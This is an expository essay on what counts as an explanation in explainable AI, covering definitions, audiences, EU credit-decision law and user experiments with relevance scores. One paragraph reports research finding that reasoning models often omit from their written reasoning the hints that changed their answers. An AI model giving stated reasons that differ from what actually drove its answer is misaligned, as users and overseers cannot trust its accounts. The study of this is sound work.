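Ordinary language supports both answers in the middle column. A textbook can contain an explanation of photosynthesis that a particular student fails to follow, but we would not say that the book had explained photosynthesis to that student. A printout of every multiplication in a large neural network is a correct account of its prediction, yet hardly anyone would call it an explanation, because no reader could follow it. It seems sensible, then, to require that a suitable reader could understand the account, even if a particular recipient does not. A lender that owes an explanation to a particular applicant has to give one that the applicant understands.

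The case for requiring the answer to be true is stronger. Suppose the lender says the applicant has not been in the job long enough, and the applicant finds this plausible and waits. More time in the job can never be enough by itself, so the lender would refuse again, and the applicant would have been better off without an answer.

Miller calls truth necessary for a good explanation, but he considers this condition met if the recipient thinks the claim is likely. He also suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the goal is to get people to trust a system or act in a beneficial way. Those goals are reasons to persuade people, but they should not change what counts as an explanation.

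Requiring explanations to be completely accurate would be too strict. Miller describes a study of song recommendations in which explanations that covered all the causes but contained errors improved people's understanding more than accurate but incomplete ones did. The explanations with errors also reduced trust, however.

The risk of satisfying but false explanations is especially clear in language models that state their reasons in words. Their answers are fluent, address the question and can name the alternative, so they meet most of Miller's criteria. But the stated reasons may not be what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%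 of the time. Both models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Zhong argues that readable reasons do not by themselves show how a model reached its decision, and that any new claim in them needs separate evidence. FaithLM can provide such evidence by intervening on the model to test whether a stated explanation matches its behaviour.

### Whether the applicant has an answer

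Relevance scores can satisfy this family of definitions if they are accurate, concern the comparison the person is asking about, and are understandable to that person. The bare list of −5, −20 and +2 fails because it leaves out the comparison. "You scored 23 points below the average applicant, mostly because of your three missed payments" explains why the applicant scored below average. To explain why it refused the loan instead of granting it, the lender should add that the applicant was 13 points short and give at least one change that would have closed the gap.

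The applicant chooses the question but doesn't decide whether the answer is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even traditional theories of explanation can accept this division, because choosing what to explain has always depended on people's interests. Once the applicant asks about the neighbour who earns 60 thousand, the score for income is −15, whether or not the applicant likes it.

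## Who the explanation is for and what they need it for

A refused applicant, a developer looking for faults and an auditor looking for discrimination may all want to understand a lender's model, but an explanation that suits one of them may be useless to another. Under several definitions, an explanation is therefore judged by who receives it and what they need it for, and European law takes much the same approach.

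### Recipient, information content and role

Montavon, Samek and Müller mention the recipient only as "the human" in their definitions. In 2019, Samek and Müller described how explanations differ in recipient, information content and role.

Their main example of how recipients differ is an AI system that analyses medical data. It could tell patients that their blood sugar is too high. Medical staff could get a more elaborate explanation, such as an unusual relation between several blood values. Hospitals or a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration might care more about the patterns the system has learned from many patients than about individual patients.

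Only the patient's explanation clearly fits Definition 2. The medical staff's explanation concerns a relation between features, which a collection of separately scored features cannot express. The regulator's explanation is not about a single example.

Recipients also need different amounts of detail. Samek and Müller suggest giving ordinary users of an image classifier a smoothed heatmap that roughly marks the important regions. Developers may need a score for every pixel, including negative scores, because the details left out of the smoothed heatmap could reveal a fault.

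Samek and Müller distinguish four kinds of explanation by their information content. The first describes what parts of the network represent, for example through prototypes, and roughly corresponds to Definition 1. The second identifies which features mattered for one prediction and roughly corresponds to Definition 2. The other two, descriptions of the model's overall behaviour and representative training examples, fit neither definition.

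Relevance scores can still be combined to explain a model's overall behaviour. A method called SpRAy groups the heatmaps of many pictures by similarity, so that each group represents one of the model's strategies. For the older classifier that relied on copyright tags to recognise horses, SpRAy found four groups: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other surroundings, a tag in an upright picture, and a tag in a wide one.

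The role of an explanation covers both the question a method answers and what people want to use the answer for, such as checking a prediction, improving the model or certifying it. Samek and Müller also write that explanations usually make patients feel better by including them in a decision, even if the patients lack the medical knowledge to check anything. This use is more doubtful, because a false explanation could have the same effect.

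### Definitions that name an audience

In 2019, W. James Murdoch and colleagues defined interpretable machine learning as extracting relevant knowledge from a model, where knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. "Relevant" here describes the whole interpretation and is unrelated to a feature's relevance score. They also ask that interpretations be descriptively accurate, meaning that they correctly capture what the model has learned. The refused applicant's scores of −5, −20 and +2 are descriptively accurate whoever reads them, but relevant only to some readers.

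In a 2020 survey, Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an AI system as explainable only relative to an audience, to which it gives details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. A claim that a model is explainable is therefore incomplete unless it names the audience. A list of scores could count as details, but it would also have to clarify how the model works, and the applicant's list does little to clarify this for someone who has never seen the formula.

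The recipient has the largest role in the definition from *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021). It describes explainability as a process in which someone gets a transparent insight into a model, interprets it using their background knowledge in a particular context, and reasons about it until they understand. Under this definition, relevance scores provide only the insight. An underwriter who knows that the average applicant has missed one payment can work out from −20 that each further missed payment lowers the score by ten points. The applicant has the same three numbers but cannot work this out without that background knowledge.

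Sokol and Flach treat understanding as a matter of degree. They contrast functional understanding, the kind Montavon and colleagues aim for, with structural understanding. Knowing that a light switch turns on a bulb is functional understanding. Structural understanding includes knowing that the switch closes an electrical circuit, which helps someone understand other devices. The applicant probably needs only functional understanding, but a developer needs structural understanding.

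They also apply this view to the term "black box", so whether a model is a black box depends on who is trying to understand it. A secret model may be transparent to the company that built it and opaque to everybody else.

One weakness of their definition is that the process has to produce understanding in "a selected group of explainees", which somebody has to select. A lender could choose its own underwriters, show that they understand the scores, and call the model explainable, even if no applicant could follow the same list. The definition works for applicants only if the lender has to treat them as the explainees.

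### Three readers of the same scores

The invented lender's formula shows how much the needs of recipients can differ, even when the model is simple and the scores are exact.

| Reader | What they want to know | What the scores offer | What else they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the model work as intended? | Unusual values that may point to a fault | The inputs, the formula and test cases |
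| Refused applicant | Is the refusal correct, and what would change it? | The main reason for a low score | The recorded details, the pass mark and a change that would be enough |
| Auditor | Does the model disadvantage a group? | Averages for each group | Scores for many applicants, their group membership and repayment records |

Suppose a software update enters one applicant's income as 30,000 thousand instead of 30 thousand. The contribution of income jumps from −5 to +14,980. A developer who scans the scores will immediately notice that something is wrong, and can tell this from the numbers alone because they already know what the numbers should look like.

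The auditor may want to know whether the model disadvantages young people. Suppose a third of all applicants are under 30 and have spent an average of one year in their current job, while the others average seven. The overall average is then still five years. Years in the job contribute −8 points for the average younger applicant and +4 for the average older one, a gap of 12 points. The refused applicant's +2 does not reveal this gap. To find it, the auditor has to combine the scores of many people with their ages, which the model does not use. Even then, the auditor cannot tell from the scores whether the gap is justified, since that depends on who repays.

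The applicant may care most about how many missed payments the lender has on record, which the list does not show. If the true number is one, the refusal is a mistake. An applicant who does not know the average or the weight cannot detect the mistake from "Missed payments: −20".

### The case for starting from a purpose

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an ICML paper, that researchers in explainable AI have mostly developed methods before deciding what the methods were for. They want researchers to state first what they are explaining, to whom and for what use.

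Their evidence comes partly from 617 papers on explainability at six recent editions of three conferences. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability. While 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model, only 11% reported a study with users.

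These figures are rough. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the error rate may be about as large as the 11% they report. The question about definitions asked for mathematical ones, so Montavon and colleagues' Definition 2, which is in words, would presumably not have counted, even though Moshkovitz and colleagues say that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical. The low share of user studies is more convincing because it was between 9% and 12% at all six conferences. However, the sample did not include conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

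Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post hoc methods. Of these, 24 (70.6%) had used feature attribution, naming 16 techniques. Another nine respondents had used only readable models, and including them lowers the share to 55.8%. Among the 34, 53% cited ease of use or good documentation as a reason for choosing a method, and 29% cited rigorous research. Fifteen people did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and fifteen had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users.

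The survey had only 34 respondents, 24 of them in academia, so it provides little evidence about lenders or hospitals. Most respondents (26) said the methods had helped significantly or moderately, but Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. They also note that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

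They argue for starting from a purpose mainly because many technical choices cannot be judged without one. For example, a LIME user has to decide how close an altered copy of the input must be to count as similar, but nobody has specified what aspect of an explanation this setting should control. Whether an explanation covers enough also depends on its use. A heatmap of a mammogram may correctly highlight a lesion the radiologist had already found, without helping the radiologist diagnose it or decide what to do next.

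Moshkovitz and colleagues regard counterfactual explanations as a better example to follow, because they have an explicit objective and people can test whether a method achieves it. Such an explanation can still be useless as advice, for example if the person would have to be younger to get a different outcome.

The paper answers three objections:

- **The field may be too young.** If many current methods are misleading, building theory on them could be a waste of time. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, and not theorems about existing ones.
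- **Trying out methods may bring faster results.** They accept that this can help practitioners in the short term, but expect clear principles to save more effort later by exposing dead ends.
- **Theory may follow practice, as it did in deep learning.** They reply that deep learning researchers could see their methods working because predictions became more accurate. Explainability has no comparable signal, so more methods would probably add to the confusion.

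The last reply is the most persuasive, although it leaves out cases where a purpose does provide a signal, such as whether developers find planted faults faster. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research that studies the inside of models mainly to understand them scientifically. They do not define explanation themselves, and call finding a definition the "holy grail" of the field.

### Whether any common standard remains

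If explanations are judged by their purpose, it is harder to say that one method is better than another. A method that helps developers may confuse applicants, and results from two different tasks can't be combined into a ranking. Researchers could also defend almost any method by finding a task it does well on. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a single universal benchmark but also ask what the "Imagenet" of explainability would be, referring to the image collection that gave computer vision a common test.

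On one view, accuracy does not depend on the audience. Murdoch and colleagues separate descriptive accuracy from relevance for this reason. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, with an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output. The lender's developer, applicant and auditor need different facts, but a false explanation would not help any of them.

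Whoever an explanation is for, it must at least be faithful to the model. Researchers test faithfulness in several ways, for example by removing features or randomising the model's weights. A method can pass one test and fail another, so this requirement is less definite than it seems.

Another answer is to decide what an explanation is for before testing it. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* proposes that anyone who presents a new method should specify a task on which it improves performance and a model of how people will use the explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that researchers should treat the value of general virtues, such as brevity or stability, as a hypothesis. For instance, researchers would have to show that shorter lists help loan applicants before using length to compare methods meant for those applicants.

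Decision theory offers a common unit for such comparisons, and Hullman recommends it as the framework in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*. In standard decision theory, the value of information is the best result one can expect with it minus the best result one can expect without it.

Suppose that contesting a refusal costs an applicant €50 worth of time and that getting the loan is worth €500. One refusal in twenty results from a mistake in the record of missed payments, and contesting succeeds only in those cases. Without an explanation, contesting brings an average of

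0.05 × 500 − 50 = −25

so it is better to accept the refusal, which brings zero. If the lender states that it has three missed payments on record, the applicants with a wrong record recognise the mistake, and only they contest. The average gain is

0.05 × (500 − 50) = 22.50

The statement is therefore worth €22.50 per refused applicant. The score "Missed payments: −20" is worth nothing for this decision if readers cannot work out the recorded number from it, but it could be very useful to a developer looking for faults.

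This calculation compares explanations for one recipient and one decision, but it does not rank them for everyone. It also assumes that applicants notice the mistake and respond sensibly, which only experiments can confirm.

### Two definitions from standards bodies

Standards bodies need terms that apply to many products, so they tend to describe recipients broadly. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology published in 2022, defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors that influence its results in a way humans can understand. A list of main factors satisfies this definition almost word for word, even without numbers, provided that people can understand the factors. The lender's list meets this condition if it includes "missed payments", but not if it includes V17, the unexplained column from the data broker. The standard does not specify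 which humans have to understand the factors, so it leaves the same gap as Definition 2.

The 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explainability" for a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output in the context of what the system is designed to do. A list of main factors does not represent the mechanism, so it does not provide explainability in this sense. It could contribute to interpretability if the lender also said what the credit score measures and what a score of −3 means for the application. NIST advises developers to adapt descriptions of how a system works to the user's role, knowledge and skills.

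The same list can therefore make a product "explainable" under the ISO definition but not under NIST's. A company that advertises explainable AI should say which definition it means.

### Explaining automated credit decisions under EU law

Under EU data protection law, an explanation has a definite recipient and purpose. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice, 2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit assessment company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her indicated very good credit, which did not fit the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this information did not let her understand how the credit assessment company had arrived at its prediction.

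"Equal weighting" is a claim about how much each feature counted. It was insufficient even though it was simple enough for anyone to read.

A court-appointed expert then proposed that the company disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the surrounding twelve months, so that the customer could check the information. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a meaningful explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible.

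The Court required a description of the procedure and principles actually applied because of what the person needs the explanation for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people express their view on a fully automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

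A bare list of main factors probably fails this test because it does not show how the lender turned the scores into a refusal. Adding the recorded details, the pass mark and a counterfactual would make it much more likely to pass. The Court did not discuss relevance scores, so these are inferences from its reasoning. A company cannot avoid the duty simply by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

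### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds a right that can also apply when a loan officer makes the decision using a model's output. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

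It is uncertain how much use an applicant can make of Article 86 in December 2026. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left that date and Article 86 unchanged, but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. One could argue that the right to an explanation already exists because Annex III lists the systems, or that it does not exist yet because no listed system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

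Some applicants may have no such right even after that date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that Annex III includes creditworthiness assessments, but systems on the market before the rules apply come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. A lender that keeps its old model might therefore not have to explain it under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions.

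A list of main factors could cover "the main elements of the decision". It cannot describe the system's role, because the relevance scores are the same whether the model's output determines the decision or a loan officer takes it into account. The lender would have to add who made the decision and how much weight that person gave to the output.

BEUC, a European consumer federation, wants more than this. It argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation should enable people to recognise violations of the AI Act and complain to an authority. The explanation should therefore reveal problems such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight. Relevance scores cannot reveal missing oversight, and they are weak evidence of biased data. BEUC is a campaign group, and its reading goes well beyond the wording of Article 86, but like the Court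 of Justice, it asks what the person needs to be able to do next. It calls for official guidelines on what companies have to provide.

Definitions that depend on the recipient and purpose support relevance scores if the recipient can use them for that purpose. A developer looking for a corrupted entry can use the lender's bare list, but an applicant who wants to contest a refusal can't, because the list lacks the context the applicant needs, even though every number on it is correct.

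## Whether relevance scores help people in experiments

If an explanation has to be useful to its recipient, researchers can test whether a list of relevance scores qualifies by giving the scores to some people, withholding them from others, and comparing how well the two groups do. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for such tests in 2017, complaining that researchers mostly judged interpretability by the rule "you'll know it when you see it".

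### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, an explanation's intended users use it in their real work. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without explanations of a model's predictions. This is the most direct test, but it takes a lot of expensive expert time.

Human-grounded evaluation replaces the real task with a simpler one that lay people can do. Researchers can then recruit many more participants and study one aspect at a time, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure. But the results may not carry over to the real task.

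Functionally grounded evaluation uses a computed measure instead of experiments with people, such as the number of rules in a list or the result of pixel-flipping. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the measure. Few researchers seem to do that validation, since papers on explainability rarely report a user study.

### What the measures test

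The best-known measure is forward simulation. Participants see an explanation and an input, and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In other experiments, people try to spot the model's mistakes, or researchers measure joint accuracy. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2024 survey of experiments like these, describes measuring joint accuracy as comparing a person working with an AI system to the person or the system alone. In many experiments, participants also report how well they think they understood.

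| Measure | In the loan example, a participant would | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict whether the lender accepts a new applicant | Definitions that require a functional understanding of the model |
| Counterfactual simulation | Say what would turn a refusal into an acceptance | Whether the recipient could act on the explanation, one of Wachter and colleagues' aims |
| Error detection | Notice an income entered as 30,000 thousand | Definitions tied to a purpose, here a developer's |
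| Joint accuracy | Decide on loans with the model's help | Definitions tied to a purpose, here a loan officer's |
| Self-reported understanding | Rate how well they understand the model | Only whether the explanation satisfies the recipient |

None of these measures tests Montavon and colleagues' Definition 2, because a list can satisfy that definition even if nobody reads it.

Forward simulation may not test understanding if the explanation reveals the model's output. The refused applicant's scores of −5, −20 and +2 add up to −23, so anyone who knows that the average credit score is 20 can work out that this applicant scored −3 without learning anything about how the model treats income. Experimenters therefore either hide the explanations during the test or use ones that do not reveal the output.

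### Wolves, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people predict a model's classifications. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images together with the model's classifications, then predicted how it would classify seven new ones. Most groups saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them when making their predictions.

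One model had learned to distinguish huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another classified leaves from two plant families that lay people could not easily tell apart. A third classified ImageNet photographs of red foxes and kit foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, the model was wrong about half of the images shown, so participants could not succeed just by recognising the animal.

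The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last session for some of the groups. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions using one of the network's last layers, while SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Heatmap shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Whatever stands out in the image, ignoring the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
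| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three sessions, three of the six methods helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, and three with the leaves. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly in both tasks. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

Heatmaps tended to be less helpful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in the two classes. If a heatmap highlights snow, people can see what the model is responding to. If it highlights a fox's ears, they still don't know whether the model is responding to pointed ears or broad ones. Colin and colleagues conclude that heatmaps show "where" to look but not "what" matters there. Poor faithfulness does not seem to explain the failure, because some of the methods that scored highest on a removal test similar to pixel-flipping were among the least useful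 to people. The complexity of the heatmaps did not explain it either.

This is plausible and fits Sheh and Monteath's distinction between knowing which attributes a model used and knowing how it used them. But the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, which also differ in many other ways.

### How correct the highlights have to be

Existing explanation methods differ in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only how correct the explanations were. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw wavy lines that an AI system had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line was a random walk with an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The peak or valley covered 15% of the line's length, and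 random bumps of similar size made it hard to find.

A heatmap over the line indicated which stretch the classification depended on. In one group, the highlights matched the added peak or valley, apart from some noise. In the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlights sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted stretch was correct. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the classification of 20 more without feedback. The heatmap stayed visible during the test but didn't reveal the answer, because it showed only where the feature was and not whether it was a peak or a valley.

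| Correct share of the highlights | Mean accuracy (chance is 0.5) | Standard deviation | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 of 48 |

Participants did significantly worse with highlights that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

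They take this pattern as a sign of a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make no difference. However, participants in the 70% group were doing little better than guessing, so their accuracy had hardly any room to fall. The experiment shows that fairly large errors can make highlights nearly useless for this task, but it is weak evidence for a threshold.

With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 classifications correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate highlights therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the classifications, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

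Even people who predicted well often could not say what the classifier was doing. Of the 23 successful participants in the fully correct group, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine described some other pattern, and two reported none. Baer and colleagues suggest that some may have learned to use the highlights without working out the rule, or been unable to put it into words. Across all four groups, another 23 participants described only the heatmap, not the line underneath.

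Self-reported understanding was a poor guide to performance. In the group shown fully correct highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the group whose highlights were 70% correct and 37% of the group whose highlights were 55% correct, although hardly anyone in the 55% group could predict the AI. The correlation between these ratings and accuracy reached a weak to moderate level only when the highlights were fully correct.

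### What the simulated classifier allows one to conclude

Baer and colleagues decided the class of each line themselves and presented it as an AI system's output, instead of training a model. They therefore knew exactly which stretch determined the classification and could precisely control how correct the highlights were. They also assigned participants to the groups at random, so there is good evidence that the highlights caused the differences in accuracy.

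But the result does not show how much people learn from SHAP or LRP. Nobody knows where those methods would fall on this scale, and their errors may be scattered across the input instead of shifted to one side. The experiment also had no group without highlights, so it cannot show whether inaccurate highlights misled people or just failed to help.

The supposed AI system never made a mistake, either, so a highlight that correctly showed what the classifier used also showed what mattered for the task. A real model can use features that are irrelevant to the task. For example, one classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. Baer and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary the correctness of the model and of the explanation separately.

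The task was deliberately abstract so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. This makes it a good test of what people can learn from highlights alone, but an underwriter reading scores for income and missed payments would have much more prior knowledge to use.

### Catching the model's mistakes

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether people could tell when to trust a model, rather than whether they could predict its output. They asked 320 lay people to decide whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One kind of heatmap did not depend on the classifier and just highlighted the most conspicuous object. The researchers deliberately included many misclassified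 images, some of which they had altered to fool the classifier.

| Shown in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the most conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Heatmaps made almost no difference on ImageNet. For dog breeds, people did significantly worse when shown similar images or heatmaps from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the pixels that most support the label.

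The results look better for heatmaps when the analysis leaves out the altered images and weights the others by how often they occur in practice. On ImageNet, accepting every label above a certain confidence was correct 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and those who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. But the heatmap that ignored the classifier was among those that helped, so at least some of the benefit may not come from information about the classifier. For dog breeds, people with heatmaps still did worse than the confidence rule alone.

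Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers, who were correct 68.0% of the time with Grad-CAM and 76.7% with similar images. With only five people in one group and six in the other, this difference is weak evidence that similar images help more.

A more recent experiment was even less encouraging. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed 455 people images with heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME and asked whether the model's prediction was correct. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, about the rate expected from chance, although their average confidence was 73%. They gave one of the two answers in 70% of the cases where that answer was right and 67% where it was wrong, so they could barely tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

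Labarta and colleagues designed that experiment mainly to compare colour schemes, which had no significant effect on accuracy. They had no group without heatmaps, so they could not measure whether heatmaps helped. But their results show that people can easily feel confident about a heatmap that has not helped them reach the right answer.

Readable models do not necessarily solve the problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for the apartments in the experiment.

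As expected, people were best at forward simulation when they could see the weights of the two-feature model. But seeing the weights did not make them follow its predictions more closely, even though their own estimates were less accurate than the model's. The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these prices.

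Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual apartments. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out the odd combination of rooms, and people who saw the weights then did essentially no worse than people who didn't. People also corrected the model's mistakes better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

These experiments tested visible weights rather than relevance scores, although in a linear model one can calculate the scores from the weights. The participants who were better at predicting the model's output were worse at catching its mistakes, which is evidence against treating forward simulation as a general measure of usefulness.

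### Reading too much into the scores

People can also understand a list of scores correctly and still draw false conclusions from it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi studied this in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), using a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning and showed them three kinds of explanation for the same applicant: SHAP scores, a counterfactual explanation, and curves showing how the output would change if one feature varied.

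All nine could tell from the SHAP scores which features mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the result. But four also took the scores to show what would happen if a feature increased. One of them reasoned that the features with negative scores must have low values, so the applicant should raise them. By that reasoning, an applicant with a negative score for the number of missed payments should miss more of them. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out this inference for rich classes of models.

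The other explanations led to similar mistakes. Seven participants assumed that the features in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important for the original prediction, and all nine tried to infer feature importance from the shape of the curves.

Xuan and colleagues then showed participants all three explanations together, which provided enough information to answer every question, but participants often kept their earlier interpretations and sometimes thought another explanation confirmed them. A chatbot that answered questions by showing a suitable explanation did not reliably correct these interpretations either, because it never told participants why their original inference was wrong.

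A larger online experiment with 316 people tested a chatbot as a remedy. Half of the groups saw SHAP scores and half saw the curves. For each type, one group received only the explanation and a short note about it. A second group could question a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation did not contain the answer. For a third group, the chatbot also provided a different explanation that contained the answer. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four of them, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

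| Support given with the SHAP scores | Answerable questions, % correct | Unanswerable questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 67.6 | 28.7 |
| Chatbot that points out the limits | 79.2 | 49.7 |
| Chatbot that also gives a suitable explanation | 80.4 | 65.7 |

Pointing out the limits improved recognition of unanswerable questions by 21 percentage points, and adding a suitable explanation improved it by another 16. For the curves, the figures were 16.4%, 34.3% and 60.6%.

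Some of this improvement may have other causes. Participants with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants, and the whole study took them about 16 minutes instead of 10. They may also have learned that "cannot tell" was often the right response. But simply choosing it more often would have lowered their scores on the answerable questions, and those scores were higher. The test followed immediately after the practice, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

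The comparison with the short note matters most for refused applicants, because lenders are more likely to send a list with a note than to provide a chatbot. People given a list and a note failed to recognise more than two thirds of the questions that the scores could not answer.

### Why the results differ

Other studies have found clear benefits. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts checking electronic products for defects were more precise with explainable AI than with a system that gave no explanations, and took no longer to decide. Nguyen and colleagues list earlier studies in which relevance scores helped people classify books and film reviews, detect fake reviews, and predict from medical records which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. But in a study of house prices, the scores helped little and sometimes did harm.

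Reviews report mixed results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results on trust, usability, understanding and the joint accuracy of people and AI were often inconsistent. It also describes an experiment in which people working with an AI system outperformed the system alone, but explanations of single predictions added no significant benefit over confidence scores.

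This is partly because different tasks require different information. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of checking whether a lender's model used a protected feature, such as sex, in a particular decision. Any faithful explanation that lists all the features used may be enough for this, but it would not show an applicant how a higher income would affect the decision. The paper therefore argues that testing a fixed set of methods, such as LIME and SHAP, on one task gives little guidance on which to choose for another. It proposes comparing properties of explanations, first with simulated users and then with real ones.

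Whether relevance scores help probably also depends on the type of data. A highlighted word or a named table column shows what evidence the model used and where it is, but a highlighted image patch often shows only its location. This would explain why several of the successes involved text or tables, although the study of house prices shows that scores for named columns don't always help.

People can use prior knowledge to fill in what relevance scores leave out. Nguyen and colleagues point out that about half of ImageNet consists of man-made things, many of them familiar, whereas few lay people can tell similar dog breeds apart. Someone who knows what a kettle looks like can judge whether a heatmap highlights one. But prior knowledge also makes experiments harder to interpret, because people may recognise the kettle without using the heatmap.

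Joint accuracy can also rise just because explanations persuade people to accept more of the model's predictions. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, and a person working alone in 80%. If an uninformative explanation persuades the person to accept every prediction, joint accuracy rises to 90%, although the person has learned nothing and catches no mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of text classification in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions, whether or not those decisions were correct. Experiments that report only overall accuracy cannot rule out this effect.

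### Consequences for definitions that require understanding

Palacio and colleagues' definition requires an explanation to help a human understand something. Applied strictly, it makes Grad-CAM heatmaps explanations for many of the participants who studied huskies and wolves, but apparently not for those who studied foxes. Whether a method produces explanations then depends on the task and the recipients, so a claim that it does produce them should name both.

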